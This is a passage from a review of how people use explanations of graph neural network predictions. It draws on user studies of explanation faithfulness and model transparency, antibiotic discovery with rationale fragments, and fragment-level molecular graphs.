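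*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing a real decision. Its model, TxGNN, predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease and explains each prediction by paths that link the drug to the disease through a graph of medical knowledge. In a pilot study, five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 predictions, 12 of them correct. Huang and colleagues describe the results as encouraging for accuracy, trust, usefulness and time. The participants' accuracy should be compared with 75%, the score for accepting every prediction.

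TxGNN explains its predictions by connections, showing each link on a path between the drug and the disease. Huang and colleagues chose this format because it had improved clinicians' comprehension and satisfaction in an evaluation. The selected edges also did well on a test of faithfulness. The model's predictive score was 0.886 with only the 15% of edges that the explanation method rated above 0.5, compared with 0.890 with the full graph and 0.628 without those edges. But TxGNN predicts links between nodes rather than labelling whole graphs.

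None of these studies compared explanations by parts alone with explanations by parts and connections. An experiment to compare them could use the graphs with two grids and two houses in the order A-A-B-B or A-B-A-B. All participants would see the whole graph and the shapes the model relied on, but only one group would also see which joining edges it relied on. A second task, in which the label depends only on which shapes are present, would show whether the extra information hinders participants when they don't need it.

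### How faithful does an explanation have to be?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people's understanding suffers when explanations are partly wrong. The researchers used curves instead of graphs, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map highlighted the region that a simulated AI had supposedly used. The researchers shifted this highlighted region so it overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

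The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

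The results were inconclusive for the drop from 100% to 85% overlap, but at 70% overlap or less, nobody scored above 75%. Even with perfect explanations, many participants stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. The heat map showed them where the important region was, but they had to work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other. Similarly, an explanation subgraph shows which atoms mattered but not whether their arrangement did.

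These results give a rough idea of how good an explanation of a graph needs to be. When two regions of equal size overlap by 70%, they share 0.7/1.3, or 54%, of the total area they cover. By the same measure, the best explanations for BA-2Motifs in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* scored 50%. The best score in a benchmark may therefore be too low to help many people, although people may recognise a house from a few of its nodes more easily than a peak from part of a curve.

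Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to the participants' own accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings, because researchers usually cannot tell how correct the explanations are. Baer and colleagues also describe earlier studies of image classifiers that found no clear link between an explanation's faithfulness score and how well people predicted the model's behavior or performed with its help. The explanation methods in those studies also differed in other ways, such as how complex their pictures looked.

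### Visible models and unnoticed mistakes

Models built on parts are meant to let people see how a decision comes about. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether this transparency helps in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. For nearly all the apartments, the predictions were the same in every version, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

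In the first two experiments, participants predicted the model's output best when they could see the coefficients of the two-feature model. Participants who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with those who saw none. Seeing the two coefficients did not make people follow the model more closely on typical apartments, although following it more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

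To test whether people could detect the model's errors, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced this apartment because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom. The table shows how seeing the model's coefficients affected people's ability to correct such a price.

| Experiment | Participants | Setting | Effect of visible coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
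| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to US levels | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear effect |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Participants did not have to predict the model's output | Harmful |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual number of rooms | No clear effect |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the unusual combination of rooms because the coefficients overloaded them with information. The warning drew their attention back to the combination.

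The model was wrong because it lacked an interaction effect. The value of a third bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms, but a linear model adds the same amount for every bathroom. Someone looking for this mistake could have found it in the coefficients, yet people who saw them corrected the price less. A chemist could make a similar mistake with 1-ethyl-2-nitrobenzene, where the rest of the molecule deactivates the nitro group. A list of parts with a high score for "nitro group" might draw attention away from the ethyl group next to it.

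Explanations of graph classifiers can be much larger than eight coefficients. With 100 landmarks, SLIM's table has 5,050 distinct entries, and LIME selected up to 1,000 patterns for GDLNN. Adding joint effects makes an explanation even longer. Someone may need the extra numbers to predict the label, but those numbers may also make it harder to notice something unusual.

The results may not carry over fully to graphs. The participants were laypeople working with familiar features, such as bathrooms. Experts might cope better with more numbers, but features without familiar meanings, such as landmarks, would probably be harder for anyone. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also caution that they tested only one type of model in one domain. They suggest flagging unusual cases and asking people for their own estimate first, both of which would be easy to try with molecules.

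### The search for a new class of antibiotics

Explanations by parts have also helped researchers choose which molecules to test. In a *Nature* paper published online in December 2023, Wong and colleagues looked for new antibiotics. They measured the antibiotic activity and human-cell toxicity of 39,312 compounds and used ensembles of graph neural networks to predict both properties for 12,076,365 others, according to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*. For compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, they searched for a "rationale", a fragment that the model would rate as active by itself.

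Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Compounds grouped by a shared rationale were more likely than the others to work against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. One of these groups was a new structural class that also reduced infections with drug-resistant *S. aureus* in mice.

The predictions alone would have given the researchers a ranking of individual molecules. The rationales let them group these molecules into candidate classes, which chemists can compare with known antibiotics and use to look for related compounds. The laboratory results are better evidence of usefulness than a preference survey, because they do not depend on anyone finding the explanations convincing. But enrichment alone does not show that the rationales were faithful to the model. Promising molecules often share fragments, so ordinary grouping by structural similarity might have found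 some of the same classes.

The work by Wong and colleagues supports explaining decisions by parts, but it does not show that the classifier itself must be built on parts. They used message-passing networks with pooling and found the rationales with a post hoc search. The rationales also do not show the effect of connections between separate parts.

The review describes a later model, MFAGCN, that combines the molecular graph with three standard lists of chemical substructures. It helped researchers identify functional groups that affect antibacterial activity. *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* masks chemically meaningful pieces of a molecule to explain predictions of solubility, toxicity and passage into the brain. The paper reports that the explanations agree with chemists' understanding and can help chemists spot unreliable models.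 These two uses can conflict, because an explanation that contradicts what a chemist knows may misdescribe a reliable model.

### Parts with names and parts without

A chemist can search the literature for other molecules with a nitro group, but not for landmark 17. Similarly, brain graphs often use regions from a standard atlas as nodes, so a neurologist can understand a statement about a connection between two of them.

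Even in chemistry, many useful parts have no common name. *Multi-Granular Rationale-Guided Molecular LLM for Property Prediction* (2026) divides molecules in three ways, masks each piece to measure its effect, and passes the five with the largest effects to a language model as text. It names functional groups but writes larger frameworks and other fragments in SMILES, a notation in which a benzene ring is "c1ccccc1". A chemist can draw the structure from such a string, so a part without a name can still have a definite meaning.

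In *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026) choose chemical fragments before training and use them as the nodes of the graph. For example, 4-nitroaniline would become a chain of three nodes if the fragments were the ring and its two attached groups. A method that scores edges could then give the bond between the ring and the nitro group its own score. Across four types of model and four prediction tasks, the fragment graphs were about five times smaller than the atom graphs and gave the same accuracy.

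The explanations also recovered known pharmacophores, the features of a molecule that let it bind to its target, at 1.5 times the chance rate for the enzyme BACE and 3.2 times for the enzyme PTR1. Adding up atom scores into fragment scores after training was less reliable. On BACE, its success rate was higher or lower than the fragment model's, depending on two arbitrary choices about how to combine the scores. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner argue that chemists find atom-level explanations hard to act on. Agreement with known pharmacophores makes the fragment explanations plausible, but only a study with chemists could show whether they lead to better decisions.

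A name given to one of SLIM's landmarks may fit only some of the parts assigned to that landmark. Armgaan and colleagues handle a similar problem by having the language model first write each rule as a short program, so that they can run it and compare the results with the predictions of the model being explained. On eight datasets, the rules agreed with that model on 78% to 93% of test nodes. Researchers could test a landmark's name in the same way, by counting how many of its assigned parts fit the name and how many other parts do too.

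One of these rules seemed wrong but revealed a mistake in the model. In a network of users, inactive users were mostly connected to active ones, yet the rule for "inactive" described users surrounded by other inactive users. Armgaan and colleagues checked the model's predictions and found that it also labelled the neighbours of inactive users as inactive. The rule was faithful to the model, although anyone judging it by plausibility would have rejected it.
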